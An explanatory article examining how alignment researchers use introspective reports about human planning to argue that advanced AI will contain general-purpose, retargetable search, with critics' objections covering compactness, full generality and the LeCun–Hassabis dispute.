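# Appeals to introspection in alignment arguments about general-purpose search, and their critics

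## General-purpose search and the six claims in dispute

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some writers in the field hold that the human mind contains a general problem-solving process, which a person can apply to almost any goal, and that advanced AI will contain one too. They base this partly on introspection, which means forming beliefs about one's own thinking by observing it from within. Some critics doubt that people describe their own reasoning correctly, while others doubt that even accurate descriptions of human reasoning apply to AI.

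The problem-solving process in question is a kind of search, in the computer science sense, and route-finding is the usual way to explain it.

### Finding a route

Route-planning software finds the shortest road from Los Angeles to Seattle by working on pieces of routes. Writing down complete routes at random and keeping the shortest would be hopeless, because a real road map has far too many. A standard algorithm, A* ("A star"), scores each place it might pass through by adding the road distance from the start to that place and the straight-line distance from there to the destination. It explores the place with the lowest score first. San Francisco is about 380 miles by road from Los Angeles and 680 in a straight line from Seattle, so its score is 1,060. Phoenix scores about 370 plus 1,110, or 1,480. The whole drive to Seattle is only about 1,140 miles, so the algorithm finishes without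 exploring the roads beyond Phoenix.

The straight-line distance is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that narrows a search or supplies an answer without a full search. The road map serves as a world model, a system's stored knowledge of how its surroundings work, which it uses to predict the results of actions. If the destination changes from Seattle to Denver, San Francisco's score rises to about 1,330, while Las Vegas scores about 880, so the algorithm searches eastward. The map, the heuristic and the procedure stay the same. A process is retargetable if, as here, it can serve a different goal when only the goal supplied to it changes.

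The wider notion comes from *What's General-Purpose Search* by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022). He defined general-purpose search as a process that takes in any goal or problem from a wide class and returns a plan for it. The definition specifies the input and output but not the steps between them. It leaves out much of what people mean by problem-solving, including gathering information, updating the world model and carrying out the plan. The process also doesn't have to solve every problem, which no feasible computer could do. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, found the definition slightly too loose, because a formula for fitting a line to data also takes in problems and returns solutions. He would reserve the word "search" for processes that weigh proposals.

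Straight-line distance is a helpful heuristic for planning a road trip but not for moderating an online debate, and a planner that had to learn new heuristics for each new task would hardly be general. Wentworth had two answers to this problem. The first is that there are general methods for producing heuristics. The best understood is relaxation, which means ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution as a guide to the full one. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze makes the shortest path a straight line, and the length of that line is the straight-line distance heuristic. His second answer is that heuristics tend to depend much more on the surroundings than on the goal. Someone with very little free time should look for a gap in the calendar first, whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout. Search is also recursive.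 On a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, getting to Sacramento is a smaller problem of the same kind, and a retargetable process can call itself to solve it.

### Why alignment researchers care

If an AI system contains one search process with a replaceable goal, researchers could try to align the system by finding and setting that goal. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal depends on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. It also assumes that the AI will end up with an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends, and that training will produce a retargetable internal search process. If both assumptions hold, a researcher would locate the concept and the search process, then rewire the process so that the concept becomes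 its goal.

Writing the goal in by hand is attractive because it would remove the problem of inner alignment altogether. Researchers distinguish outer alignment, the task of choosing the right target for an AI, from inner alignment, the task of making sure that the trained system actually aims at that target rather than at something else that scored well in training. Wentworth complained that rival schemes only move the inner problem from one black box to another. He acknowledged that someone would still have to pick the target, and he did not think the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would be fatal. Even so, it was still the final step of his research plan in *The Plan*, the yearly update he published at the end of 2025 (Wentworth 2025).

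Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubted that capable systems would be built this way. One of them pointed to Stockfish, a chess program. Its search is retargetable, but much of its strength comes from heuristics for judging who is likely to win and from tables of solved endgames, which would be worthless if its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. On this view, pressure for efficiency pushes trained systems towards specialization, and a system with a new goal written into it might be bad at pursuing it. Wentworth's side can answer that the most dangerous AI will not be that specialized, because it will have to cope with unfamiliar tasks.

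Another commenter brought human psychology into the argument about machines by asking whether one could retarget an adult human's search, given full knowledge of the brain and the power to edit it. The commenter expected the answer to be no. Wentworth expected "basically 'yes'", though he thought the result would be quite different from a normal human. His evidence was that people already take on arbitrary jobs and work out how to do them.

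The main alternative is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active only in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a "friendship-shard", which forms through rewarding moments with a friend and draws a person to spend time with that friend when the friend is nearby. If an AI is a bundle of such influences, it has no single place where a researcher could write a goal. Developers would have to shape which influences form during training, or find and adjust many of them afterwards.

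Preferences are coherent if they are consistent enough that an observer could describe them as maximizing a single utility function, a score that ranks every possible outcome. Someone who would pay to swap tea for coffee, coffee for juice and juice for tea has no such ranking. Daniel Filan contrasted coherent preferences with shards when he introduced Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), saying that superhuman AI might look like ruthless, coherent optimization or like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

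### Six claims that can come apart

Arguments about "general intelligence" or "search" involve at least six claims, and the evidence for them differs a great deal. Writers on both sides tend to write as though they had to accept or reject all the claims together.

Suppose Ana learns on Monday that her late aunt's piano has to be out of a third-floor flat by Saturday. She has never moved a piano or given one away, but by Friday evening it is in a church hall.

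This illustrates the *capacity claim*, that people can pursue a very wide range of goals, including ones someone has just given them. The claim leaves open how they do it.

The *process claim* is that people reach such goals by searching for plans, using constraints, subproblems and heuristics. For example, Ana sees that the stairwell is narrow and the deadline close. She splits the job into finding someone to take the wardrobe and finding transport, and starts with the first because that person may have a van. But she could also have succeeded without this search, by remembering how her brother got rid of a wardrobe, copying him, and then doing whatever the first person she reached by phone suggested. A large enough stock of remembered cases and habits would cover a great many goals, so the capacity claim can be true even if the process claim is false. Wentworth himself thinks that most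 people rely mostly on stored answers and spend little of their time searching.

Even if Ana did search, the *single-mechanism claim* would not follow. This claim holds that one goal-neutral mechanism does the searching whatever the goal. Ana might instead have one planner for moving heavy objects around corners, another for persuading people and a third for fitting errands into a week. Each would search in the full sense of the process claim, but with its own methods and failures. From outside, the result could look much the same. The difference matters for retargeting, because a researcher who edited one planner would leave the others unchanged.

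The *full-generality claim* is stronger still. It holds that the mechanism can handle any kind of problem, limited only by speed and memory, and that a mind either has it or lacks it. Thane Ruthenis (2023) defends both parts in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. For Ruthenis, Ana could in principle understand any system, given enough time and paper, and no animal or machine has a partial version of what lets her do so. If one mechanism planned the piano move, the funeral and her tax return, but could not represent some other problems, the single-mechanism claim would be true of her and the full-generality claim false. Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search fits this weaker case, since it requires only that the search handle a broad range of problems.

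The *coherence claim* is that minds with such a mechanism are drawn towards coherent preferences. If so, Ana will tend to notice that she wants both an empty flat and a reminder of her aunt, and will try to settle the matter in a way she can stick to. Yet a perfect planner need not do so. She could plan to give the piano away on Friday, plan equally well to get it back on Sunday, and start again the following week. A retargetable process accepts whatever goal it receives, but retargetability alone doesn't constrain the order in which goals arrive. Ruthenis, who believes in the pull towards coherence, also accepts that a general intelligence need not have a fixed goal. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist (2022) describes the limiting case, a "wrapper-mind" whose abilities all serve one fixed goal, and points out that humans, the only beings known at the time to have human-level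 intelligence, are not like that.

The coherence claim is also conditional, unlike the earlier ones. It concerns what happens to minds that have the mechanism, so it could be true even if Ana lacks the mechanism, and evidence that she has it would not establish the pull.

The last claim, the *carry-over claim*, is that sufficiently capable trained AI systems will have the same mechanism and tendencies. On this claim, an AI agent given an email account, a budget and the job of rehoming the piano will plan as Ana does and feel the same pressure towards consistency, or at least behave as if it did. This claim could be false even if all five claims about Ana are true. Her way of planning might depend on how brains grow, or on a childhood among people who asked her to explain herself, and a system with a different structure and training might rehome the piano in a different way.

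A critic can make either of the two replies without the other. If people misreport their own reasoning, Ana's account of how she planned is weak evidence about Ana, and the process claim loses support whether or not human facts carry over to AI. If human facts do not carry over, her account may be entirely accurate and still be no guide to the agent. A critic can also reject the carry-over claim while accepting that AI systems search. Wentworth's main argument for search in trained networks does not depend on how humans plan. The argument is that training favours compact solutions, and one reusable search process is more compact than many separate routines.

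### What counts as an appeal to introspection

An argument appeals to introspection when its support comes from how thinking seems to the thinker. The plainest form is an explicit report. For example, a commenter called Shiroe objected to nostalgebraist's post, which describes human values as changeable and conditional, by writing "My values don't vary depending on any environmental input". Shiroe cited no observations of anyone's conduct, so the objection rests only on how Shiroe's values seem to Shiroe.

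A narrated example of planning is a less obvious appeal to introspection, because the writer may never mention introspection. One example is Wentworth's account of a person working out when to buy groceries, which he tells as a string of first-person thoughts. Readers can check whether the thoughts occur in that order, or at all, only by seeing whether the story feels familiar.

Other writers ask readers to observe their own thinking. Ruthenis asks them to imagine that they have forgotten noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), are told the rules again, and have an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects that they would win easily, mainly by analysing the rules and less by playing practice games in their heads. Ruthenis calls such reasoning "arguments-from-introspection". When a critic complained that the essay was not based on anything, Ruthenis replied that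 it rested on a wealth of data about human cognition and behaviour, and that citing psychology experiments might make such arguments look less like "arbitrary philosophical navel-gazing".

Observing what people do is a different kind of evidence from introspection, even when the same writer supplies both. Wentworth opens his post on search with a list of tasks that one man had to do for his job over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Wentworth says he knows the man did a decent job because he was one of the people the work was for. Anyone with access to the emails could confirm or correct the list without asking the man how the work felt. The list directly supports only the capacity claim, because it would look the same whether the man had searched for plans, copied old ones or muddled through.

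Many passages mix the two kinds of evidence, so each sentence has to be assessed separately. The prediction that a beginner with an hour to think will beat a random player is about behaviour, and an experimenter could easily test it. But Ruthenis also says the beginner does this mostly by abstract analysis, which is a claim about how the beginner thinks during that hour, and relies on readers recognizing themselves in the description to support it.

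## How planning is described from the inside

The list of jobs in Wentworth's post on search shows little about how the man did them, but Wentworth adds that the man did most of them only once. Few people regularly find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, so he was probably not repeating a stored routine from start to finish. But he could still have combined familiar steps for each job, such as writing to everyone he knew and seeing who answered.

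Wentworth describes a shopping trip to try to show how people find plans. He wrote the post after finding that many people who doubted his alignment proposal pictured search as "babble and prune", which means generating whole candidate plans, throwing out the bad ones and repeating. He agreed that this is usually very inefficient, but thought people search differently.

### A grocery trip, step by step

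Suppose someone has to buy groceries on Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. They can choose from 12 shops and set out on any hour or half-hour from 8:00 to 19:30. That makes 24 starting times a day, 72 over the three days, and 864 combinations of time and shop. A planner using babble and prune would try out combinations from these 864.

In Wentworth's account, the shopper pays attention to constraints instead. A taut constraint leaves few options and a slack one leaves many. Location is slack, because there is a shop near almost anywhere the shopper might be, so it can wait. The calendar is taut, with only three free hours:

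| Free hour | Where the shopper is before | Where the shopper goes next |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Office | Office |
| Wednesday, 13:00 | Dentist | Office |
| Thursday, 17:30 | Office | Home |

The shopper first looks for a free hour and ignores every other constraint. This is an example of relaxation, and it cuts 72 starting times to three. The shopper then puts the other constraints back. For each free hour, the shopper picks the shop closest to where they will be before and after, which leaves three plans. Frozen food has to go straight home, which rules out Tuesday and Wednesday. The shopper will therefore go on Thursday at 17:30, and can work out the exact route and the space in the car later.

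If a meeting took up that hour on Thursday, the shopper would have the new problem of freeing the hour, with its own constraints, such as when the other people can meet. A retargetable process can call itself on this smaller problem, get back a plan for moving the meeting, and resume planning the grocery trip. A process that could only plan grocery trips couldn't solve the smaller problem, which is why Wentworth thinks that recursion favours retargetable search.

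A maze shows more exactly why relaxation works. Suppose the exit is three squares east and four squares north of the start, so the straight-line distance is five squares. One passage leads a square north, to a point about 4.2 squares from the exit, and another leads a square west, to a point about 5.7 away. The heuristic favours going north first, which may lead to a dead end. But the straight-line distance never overstates how far away the exit is, because walls can only make a path longer. If the search has already found a route of nine squares, it can drop a passage that has used six squares to reach a point four from the exit, since any route that way is at least ten squares long. The calendar step is safe for the same reason. A plan that fails when time is the only constraint will also fail when all the constraints apply.

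Leon Lang, a commenter who also raised the example of chess players trying out moves, asked whether babbling had gone away, since an app that lists the open shops has to search its database to find them. Wentworth replied that babble is fine for small problems but scales very badly. Checking three free hours is easy, but a plan with six separate choices and ten options for each has a million versions. In his view, most of the work is reducing a big problem to small ones. Lang also doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, since a planner must already see the trip in terms of times, places and frozen food before it can ignore any of them. Wentworth's reply did not address this doubt, which leaves a real gap, because an example on paper lists the constraints in advance and a real planner has to find them.

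Wentworth gives two reasons why heuristics derived by relaxing a problem's constraints should be useful for many different goals. The first is that a person's environment imposes the same limits on almost everything they do, including physical laws, legal rules, and a fixed amount of time and money. The second is that distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few summary quantities. For example, the shopper's employer affects the trip mainly through the hours spent at work. Both reasons are claims about the world that could be true regardless of how planning feels.

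### Steps that nobody observes

Wentworth says that the shopper's reasoning happens "mostly at the subconscious level". If so, nobody can have observed most of the steps from the inside. Some are plausibly conscious, such as remembering the frozen food, and a bystander could see the shopper open the calendar. Wentworth must have inferred the rest from what a sensible planner would need to do, but presents them as a stream of thought.

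The inference may well be correct, but the evidence for it is then people's behavior, which other explanations also fit. Someone who always shops on the way home from work on Thursdays would be in the same shop at the same time, and might give the same tidy account if a friend asked.

Changing the circumstances would help to tell the two apart. Suppose the shopper has a free week, but the only shop opens for just two hours on Wednesday. Someone who looks for the taut constraint will now start with the opening hours, while someone following the old habit will set off on Thursday and find the shop closed. Wentworth reports no test of this kind. Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter, proposed a similar test for machines, checking whether a system can generate new heuristics for new tasks or only reuses a few old ones.

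Wentworth also compares human planning with A*. Alex Turner, one of the developers of shard theory, suggested the name "general-purpose planning" instead of "general-purpose search", because he thought "search" wrongly brought to mind A* and similar algorithms. He didn't think "planning" was ideal either, since a branch of AI already uses the word. Wentworth replied that he wanted people to think of A*, because he expected human search to differ from babble and prune in many of the ways A* does. He thought this made sense, since people come up with algorithms like A* by thinking about how a human would solve the problem better. The reply left Turner confused about what the post was arguing.

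If Wentworth is right about where such algorithms come from, the resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. Designers who model an algorithm on their own idea of how they think will produce something that matches that idea, whether or not it is accurate. The same problem applies to the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s. A* has been proven to find shortest routes under suitable conditions, but the proof doesn't show that people plan that way.

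Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that training does not select for search inside a network, agreed with much of Wentworth's account of human problem-solving. Both thought that people rely heavily on abstractions and analogies and directly evaluate few complete options. Wentworth regarded this as an advanced kind of search, while Vendrov thought it was not very search-like because so little of it consists of evaluating possibilities. Even a perfectly accurate introspective report would therefore not settle whether human problem-solving is search unless they first agreed on what counts as search.

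### Why training might favour search

Wentworth takes his compactness argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The paper uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that itself searches for ways to meet an objective.

Compact solutions have an advantage in neural networks because more settings of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, produce them. If a behaviour needs only a few parameters to have particular values, the others are free to vary. Suppose that each parameter that matters has to fall in one particular tenth of its range. A thousandth of all possible settings then produce a behaviour that depends on three parameters, and a millionth produce one that depends on six. A random setting is therefore a thousand times more likely to produce the simpler behaviour.

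Wentworth next argues that search is compact when the problems are varied. Storing a route from each of 1,000 towns to every other would mean storing 999,000 routes, but a map and one route-finding procedure could replace them all. He adds that the network must be able to represent such a procedure and that its training must be varied enough to reward it.

In the comments, Ruthenis added that agents often face problems whose answers they could not have memorized, and that if failure is fatal, this directly pressures them to be general. Wentworth agreed that this was important and missing from his post. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, thought the conclusion was nearly a tautology, because training explores a space of possible circuits that includes search algorithms. But that space also includes huge tables of stored answers, so the conclusion still depends on which of the two training is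 more likely to reach.

Vendrov objected that the compactness argument was wrong about gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. Developers often combine it with weight decay, which also shrinks the parameters a little at each step. In Vendrov's view, training this way favours solutions with a small L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, which is not the same as a short description. A hundred different parameters of about 0.5 each have a norm of about 5, half that of a single parameter of 10, but they take much longer to write down. Vendrov cited work by Neel Nanda in which weight decay slowly selected a general algorithm over memorized answers.

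Vendrov's other evidence came from distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. If large networks had so many parameters to spare, he argued, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. In practice he saw models shrink only by a factor of about two before performance fell sharply.

Lucius Bushnaq answered both points. On the L2 norm, he had some mathematics suggesting that the two measures might be nearly equivalent. In a network with more parameters than it needs, a region of good settings is larger when the network computes fewer and smaller independent features. Bushnaq expected a penalty on large parameters to limit how much information passes between parts of the network, and so to reduce the number of features. His group's experiments seemed to show larger regions when connections were penalized, but he was not sure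 that anyone had tested the L2 penalty itself. Vendrov said that an equivalence would be a crux, meaning that it could change his mind.

On distillation, Bushnaq thought that having half the directions free was already a lot. He also doubted that free directions always correspond to parameters one could delete. If a network's output depends on the product of two parameters, for example, doubling one and halving the other changes nothing, but setting either to zero ruins the output. Later results also count against Vendrov's figure. Models with less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters have since outperformed it, but they used far more training data, so this is not a direct test of how much of GPT-3 was superfluous.

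Despite the objection, Vendrov moved much closer to Wentworth's view. Contrary to his own earlier post, he said that general methods for producing heuristics, such as relaxation, were a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained systems. He thought recursion was an even stronger reason, but only for networks that can run the same step repeatedly. Transformers, the design behind most language models, pass each input once through a fixed series of layers. They can get around this limit by writing out intermediate reasoning and reading it back, as current models routinely do.

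None of this depends on how thinking feels. A mathematician could settle whether a small norm implies a short description, and an experimenter could settle how far a network will compress. In a comment, Daniel Murfet asked whether any general principle of statistics implies that general-purpose search will prevail when a system learns from sequences of varying lengths, the kind of data that teaches language models to learn from examples in a prompt. The argument from compactness would need something like that principle to establish more than a plausible tendency.

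### The thinking loop

A more recent argument relies much more on readers' sense of their own minds. The alignment researcher Simon Skade published *Goal-Directed Reasoning and Why It Matters* on 30 December 2025 to explain why an AI would "want" anything. In the introduction to the series, *Overview and Foundations*, Skade summarizes the answer by saying that a mind solving a novel problem must search for plans, predict their outcomes and evaluate whether it wants those outcomes.

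Skade calls this the thinking loop and divides it into three parts. An actor proposes a plan, a model predicts what would happen, and a critic scores the result. If the score is too low, the actor proposes another plan. The terms come from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system trains on rewards and learns to predict the results of its actions. Skade claims that any very capable AI will have some similar structure, though not necessarily three separate parts.

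The examples describe what the reader's own mind does. On a drive to the doctor, the mind works back from the doctor's office to the highway and from the highway to the next left turn, too quickly for the reader to notice. As with the shopper, then, nobody could have observed these steps. Skade also says that people look ahead when they catch a ball, and that if it feels like a reflex, this is because they have poor introspective access to what is happening. That may be true, but then the feeling of catching a ball cannot be evidence for the loop either. Some psychologists think instead that a fielder runs so that the ball appears to rise at a steady rate, and so reaches the right place without predicting where the ball will land.

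Another of Skade's examples is stronger because other people could observe it. A driver heading to the doctor's office misses the turn and continues on the usual route to work. This suggests that habit can take over when attention lapses, and that the driver had been relying on something other than habit to get to the doctor.

Skade then asks readers how to cut a hole in a sheet of paper and climb through it. Unless they already know the puzzle, Skade expects them to have no ready-made answer, and to find one by imagining different cuts and checking whether they would work. One reader replied that their first idea, a big rectangular hole in a sheet of A4, had worked as expected, though they credited their narrow shoulders. This reader may still have searched. Sourbut had pointed out under Wentworth's post three years earlier that someone with good enough heuristics may need only one proposal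 and a quick "yes, this will work", and would have considered others if the check had failed. A single round of proposing and checking can feel the same as a lucky habit, so the reader's report cannot show which it was. The rest of the exchange was about how to define a person's values as an AI's understanding of people improves.

Skade can argue for goal-directed AI without any of these examples. In an earlier comment, Skade argued that a system has to search in some way to achieve what no human has yet achieved, because its training data contain no pattern to copy. Skade thought that a transformer that answered in one step could not be expected to solve quantum gravity, but that it might if it could query itself repeatedly or learn from its own feedback. This argument about what difficult tasks require supports some form of search, but not the loop in particular. Skade accepts that there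 are other ways to find a plan. For example, if the link between choices and outcomes is a simple linear formula, a system can calculate the right choice directly.

In the next post in the series, *What Values May an AI Learn?*, Skade warns that gradient descent may not find the solutions that seem natural to people. The warning also applies to the thinking loop. Skade draws it from a story told by Eliezer Yudkowsky about biologists who believed that predators would evolve to limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. The biologists had found a solution that appealed to them and expected evolution to find the same one. When Michael Wade later bred insects in the laboratory and selected for small populations, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae.

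The warning is mainly about what an AI will value. Skade could reply that difficult tasks force something like the loop on any mind, whatever it values. That reply relies on the argument about tasks, and the reader's experience of planning adds little to it. Skade also thinks current language models inherited a human-like order of search from human text, and that smarter systems may lose it.

A commenter on *What Values May an AI Learn?* suggested that humans and AI are more likely to have similar world models than similar critics, the part of the planning loop that judges plans. The world model has to predict its surroundings in detail, so they strongly shape it. The critic learns from reward, which is a single number and constrains it much less. On this view, an AI could understand the world in much the same terms as a human planner and still judge plans very differently.

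## The argument that human intelligence is fully general

People could plan just as Wentworth and Skade describe and still be unable to represent some kinds of problems. Thane Ruthenis argues that people can represent every kind of problem, and that an AI able to do original science will be able to as well.

Much of the pessimism in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* rests on this argument. If general intelligence is all or nothing, as Ruthenis thinks, AI will change abruptly when it becomes generally intelligent. Safety methods developed on earlier systems would then fail, and researchers would have little chance to learn from the failure.

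### The argument in steps

As a list of numbered premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Complicated things consist of simpler things that follow rules, so a mathematical description exists for everything.
2. People can model any mathematical object. If it has too many parts to hold in mind, they can use pen and paper, or treat many parts as one, as they do when they talk about a market instead of thousands of traders.
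3. People can therefore understand any system and solve problems in any environment, with no limits except memory and speed.
4. This ability resembles Turing-completeness, which a system either has or lacks.
5. General intelligence is a planning ability that can use any model the mind builds in this way. Because it depends on the modelling ability, it is also all or nothing.

A system is Turing-complete if, with unlimited memory and time, it could carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an imaginary machine, described by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1936, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules.

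Suppose a machine reads a row of opening brackets followed by closing brackets and must report whether the numbers match. If it has eight internal states and no other memory, it can't distinguish nine different counts, so at least two different numbers of opening brackets must leave it in the same state. When the number of closing brackets matches one of those counts, the machine will give the same answer for both rows and be wrong about one. Adding a counter with no upper limit solves this problem, but the machine still isn't Turing-complete. Adding a second counter makes it Turing-complete, as Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s. The two-counter machine is extremely slow, but given enough time it can compute anything that any computer can.

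Ruthenis likes the comparison because the line is so sharp, but it is harder to apply to people. One commenter saw a sharp line only between machines with infinite memory and those without, and saw a wide range of abilities in actual minds, depending on resources and accumulated knowledge. Another pointed out that the conscious mind can reliably follow only tens of steps of a program.

Someone with enough paper could follow every step of a computation without understanding the system it describes. A clerk who worked through a weather model by hand, for example, would end up with a forecast without knowing why it was going to rain. The argument that human intelligence is fully general depends on people being able to understand any system, and the case for that is much weaker than the case that they can carry out any computation.

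A sharp threshold for general intelligence also need not produce a sudden jump in ability. A third commenter illustrated this with the infinite sum 1 + r + r² + r³ + …, which is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9. The sum becomes infinite when r reaches 1, but it climbs steeply before then. If general intelligence works like this, systems just below the threshold would already be impressive and worth studying.

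Ruthenis also argues that any capable agent will need full generality. The world is too large to fit in an agent's mind, so the agent must use simplified descriptions at many levels, from particle physics to geopolitics. It can't know what the next level will be like, so it must be able to model anything. Ruthenis compares this to probability theory, whose rules follow from a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning. But an agent only has to model the levels it encounters, and those may be a small share of what is mathematically possible. Ruthenis allows in the essay that the number of truly different types of problem may be limited.

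### Planning in an unfamiliar game

The example of the player who has forgotten noughts and crosses is meant to show what planning adds to modelling. Ruthenis imagines a mind that can model any new game but whose habits of play all come from experience. It would have an accurate model of the game once it was told the rules, but it wouldn't know how to use that model until it had practised. A person, by contrast, can work out a sensible strategy from the rules alone.

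A person can guess from the rules of noughts and crosses that the centre is a good place to start, because four of the eight winning lines pass through it, compared with three through each corner and two through the middle of each side. Ruthenis thinks that animals, by contrast, learn what a thing is and what to do about it at the same time. An animal that tastes a new fruit learns both the concept of the fruit and a rule about eating it.

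People surely can play a new game sensibly on the first attempt, but a large stock of heuristics about games would explain this without a fully general planner. The player in the example has forgotten only one game. They still remember others, and know about blocking an opponent and threatening two things at once. Ruthenis argues that a language model's success at a newly invented game wouldn't prove much because the game might closely resemble ones in the training data, and the same caution should apply to people.

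The commenter cfoster0 thought that machines had crossed the threshold for generality long ago, since very simple systems are Turing-complete, but that Turing-completeness doesn't make useful programs easier to find. Ruthenis answered that general intelligence requires a planner as well as Turing-completeness. cfoster0 replied that engineers had combined the two for decades without a dramatic jump in performance. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical design for an agent that plans using every computable model of its surroundings. As far as cfoster0 knew, practical approximations of AIXI had gained much less from their generality than other systems had from more ordinary improvements.

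Ruthenis thought that a general planner would be useful only to a mind that already had a complicated world model and many heuristics. Otherwise, Ruthenis argued, researchers would have found one last century, when they wrote AI programs by hand. In cfoster0's view, that older work did succeed, because it produced proof assistants, planning algorithms and constraint solvers, and it showed that different abilities benefit from different algorithms. This is close to denying the single-mechanism claim, for which Ruthenis offers little evidence apart from the comparison with Turing machines.

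### Introspection, "more or less"

Another commenter asked why AI shouldn't become general at or below the human level, where researchers could still study it safely. The commenter also asked how Ruthenis knew that humans are generally intelligent, and whether it was by introspecting and then extrapolating to other people. Ruthenis answered "More or less" and added a theoretical reason, that human understanding appears to be Turing-complete, and an empirical one, that people have yet to observe anything they can't model.

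The answer surprised the commenter, who would have relied mainly on the fact that humans have learned to do science. The commenter considered introspection and the theoretical argument minor evidence by comparison. Ruthenis asked why extrapolating to other people would be suspect, and the commenter said it wasn't. The two disagreed about how much introspection is worth to begin with.

Introspection provides very little evidence that human intelligence is fully general, because the claim covers problems that people might be unable to think about. Someone can notice what it is like to understand a chess position or to be stuck on a tax form, but not what it is like to consider a problem they can't represent. Their experience will therefore contain no such problems, whether or not any exist.

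Science is better evidence because anyone can inspect the results. Ruthenis thought it was already covered by the observation that people have met nothing they can't model. But Ruthenis's doubts about a test for AI also affect how much the history of science shows. In the test, researchers would train an AI on everything known up to some date and check whether it could make later discoveries. Ruthenis thought the AI might succeed over a short period by combining known ideas from distant fields, and that the task would be too hard for most humans as well over a long period, such as 1940 to 2020.

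If so, the record of those 80 years shows what many scientists achieved together, with instruments, libraries and each other's results, but not that each of them, let alone everyone else, has a mind with no limit on what it can understand. Ruthenis believes that nearly all humans have the full algorithm and differ in memory, speed and skill at using it. That may be right, but the history of science would look the same if many people lacked it.

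The commenter accepted that universality is all or nothing but disagreed about the consequences. They expected the underlying abilities to grow fairly steadily, so a system could become universal without any sudden change in what it could do.

### Would a limited mind notice its limits?

When cfoster0 asked what the world would look like if there were no sharp threshold, Ruthenis answered that octopuses would often do things that worked for reasons people were fundamentally unable to understand. The universe would be full of processes that people could observe but never make sense of. Ruthenis concluded that human intelligence is fully general because people can always work out what an animal is doing and find even the alternative hard to imagine.

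In reply, cfoster0 said that the universe did look incomprehensible at first, and that people came to understand it by pooling what they learned over generations. Another commenter asked how anyone could test the claim that humans can model everything, and added, "We don't know what we don't know".

The bracket-reading machine with eight states, for example, can't tell certain long rows apart, but it still gives an answer for them, just as it does for short ones, and nothing in its states marks the answer as doubtful. If someone corrected its answers, the corrections would show that it makes mistakes. But the machine couldn't represent the pattern behind those mistakes, so it couldn't distinguish them from random errors.

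People also meet many things that look random. Most of them probably are random, or merely complicated, but a pattern beyond human understanding would look much the same. For example, a short program can produce encrypted messages that look like noise to anyone without the key. Ruthenis could say that this is only a limit of speed, because an eavesdropper with unlimited time could try every key. But one could say the same of almost any failure to understand something, so it is hard to see what failure would count against full generality.

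A limited mind can sometimes discover its limits. Colour-blind people often learn about their condition from others who see differences that they don't. Mathematicians have proved that no computer program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. So the absence of any known limit in kind, rather than degree, is some evidence that people have none. The evidence is weak because humanity has had no more capable species to compare itself with, and a proof can only concern limits that someone has described.

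The argument also depends on what counts as understanding. As cfoster0 observed, people say they understand 16-dimensional space, although nobody can reliably picture it. They use equations instead, which computers can also use. If using equations counts as understanding, it is easier to believe that people can model anything, but harder to deny that machines can too.

Some people who believe in general intelligence think humans have it only to a degree. The reference entry *general intelligence* describes people as "not perfectly general", because they learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, even though calculus is objectively much easier. According to the entry, people are still general enough to have discovered special relativity and built skyscrapers without any inborn ability to do either. Ruthenis could attribute the difference in how easily people learn walking and calculus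 to conscious reasoning having little access to the rest of the mind. But the entry treats generality as a matter of degree, and partial generality is enough to explain relativity and the skyscrapers.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two AI researchers publicly disagreed about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said in a podcast interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that humans are highly specialized. He thought people seem general to themselves because they can only consider problems they can imagine.

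Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Any finite system has to specialize to some degree, he wrote, but a general one could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and the Boeing 747.

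LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about vocabulary. He accepted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing-complete, but said such a person would be hopelessly inefficient at the vast majority of computations. He gave the example of the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images. A rule that answers yes or no to every image could need one bit per image, and that number of bits has more than 300,000 digits. LeCun estimated that the brain's connections can hold about 3 × 10^15 bits, a 16-digit number, so almost all possible rules are too complex for any brain to represent.

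The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every physical object, including any computer. Nearly all of those rules are also long lists with no pattern, and Ruthenis can reply that the real world mostly consists of patterns with short descriptions. LeCun's remark about imagination does more damage to Ruthenis's argument, because it explains why people would believe their intelligence was general even if it weren't.

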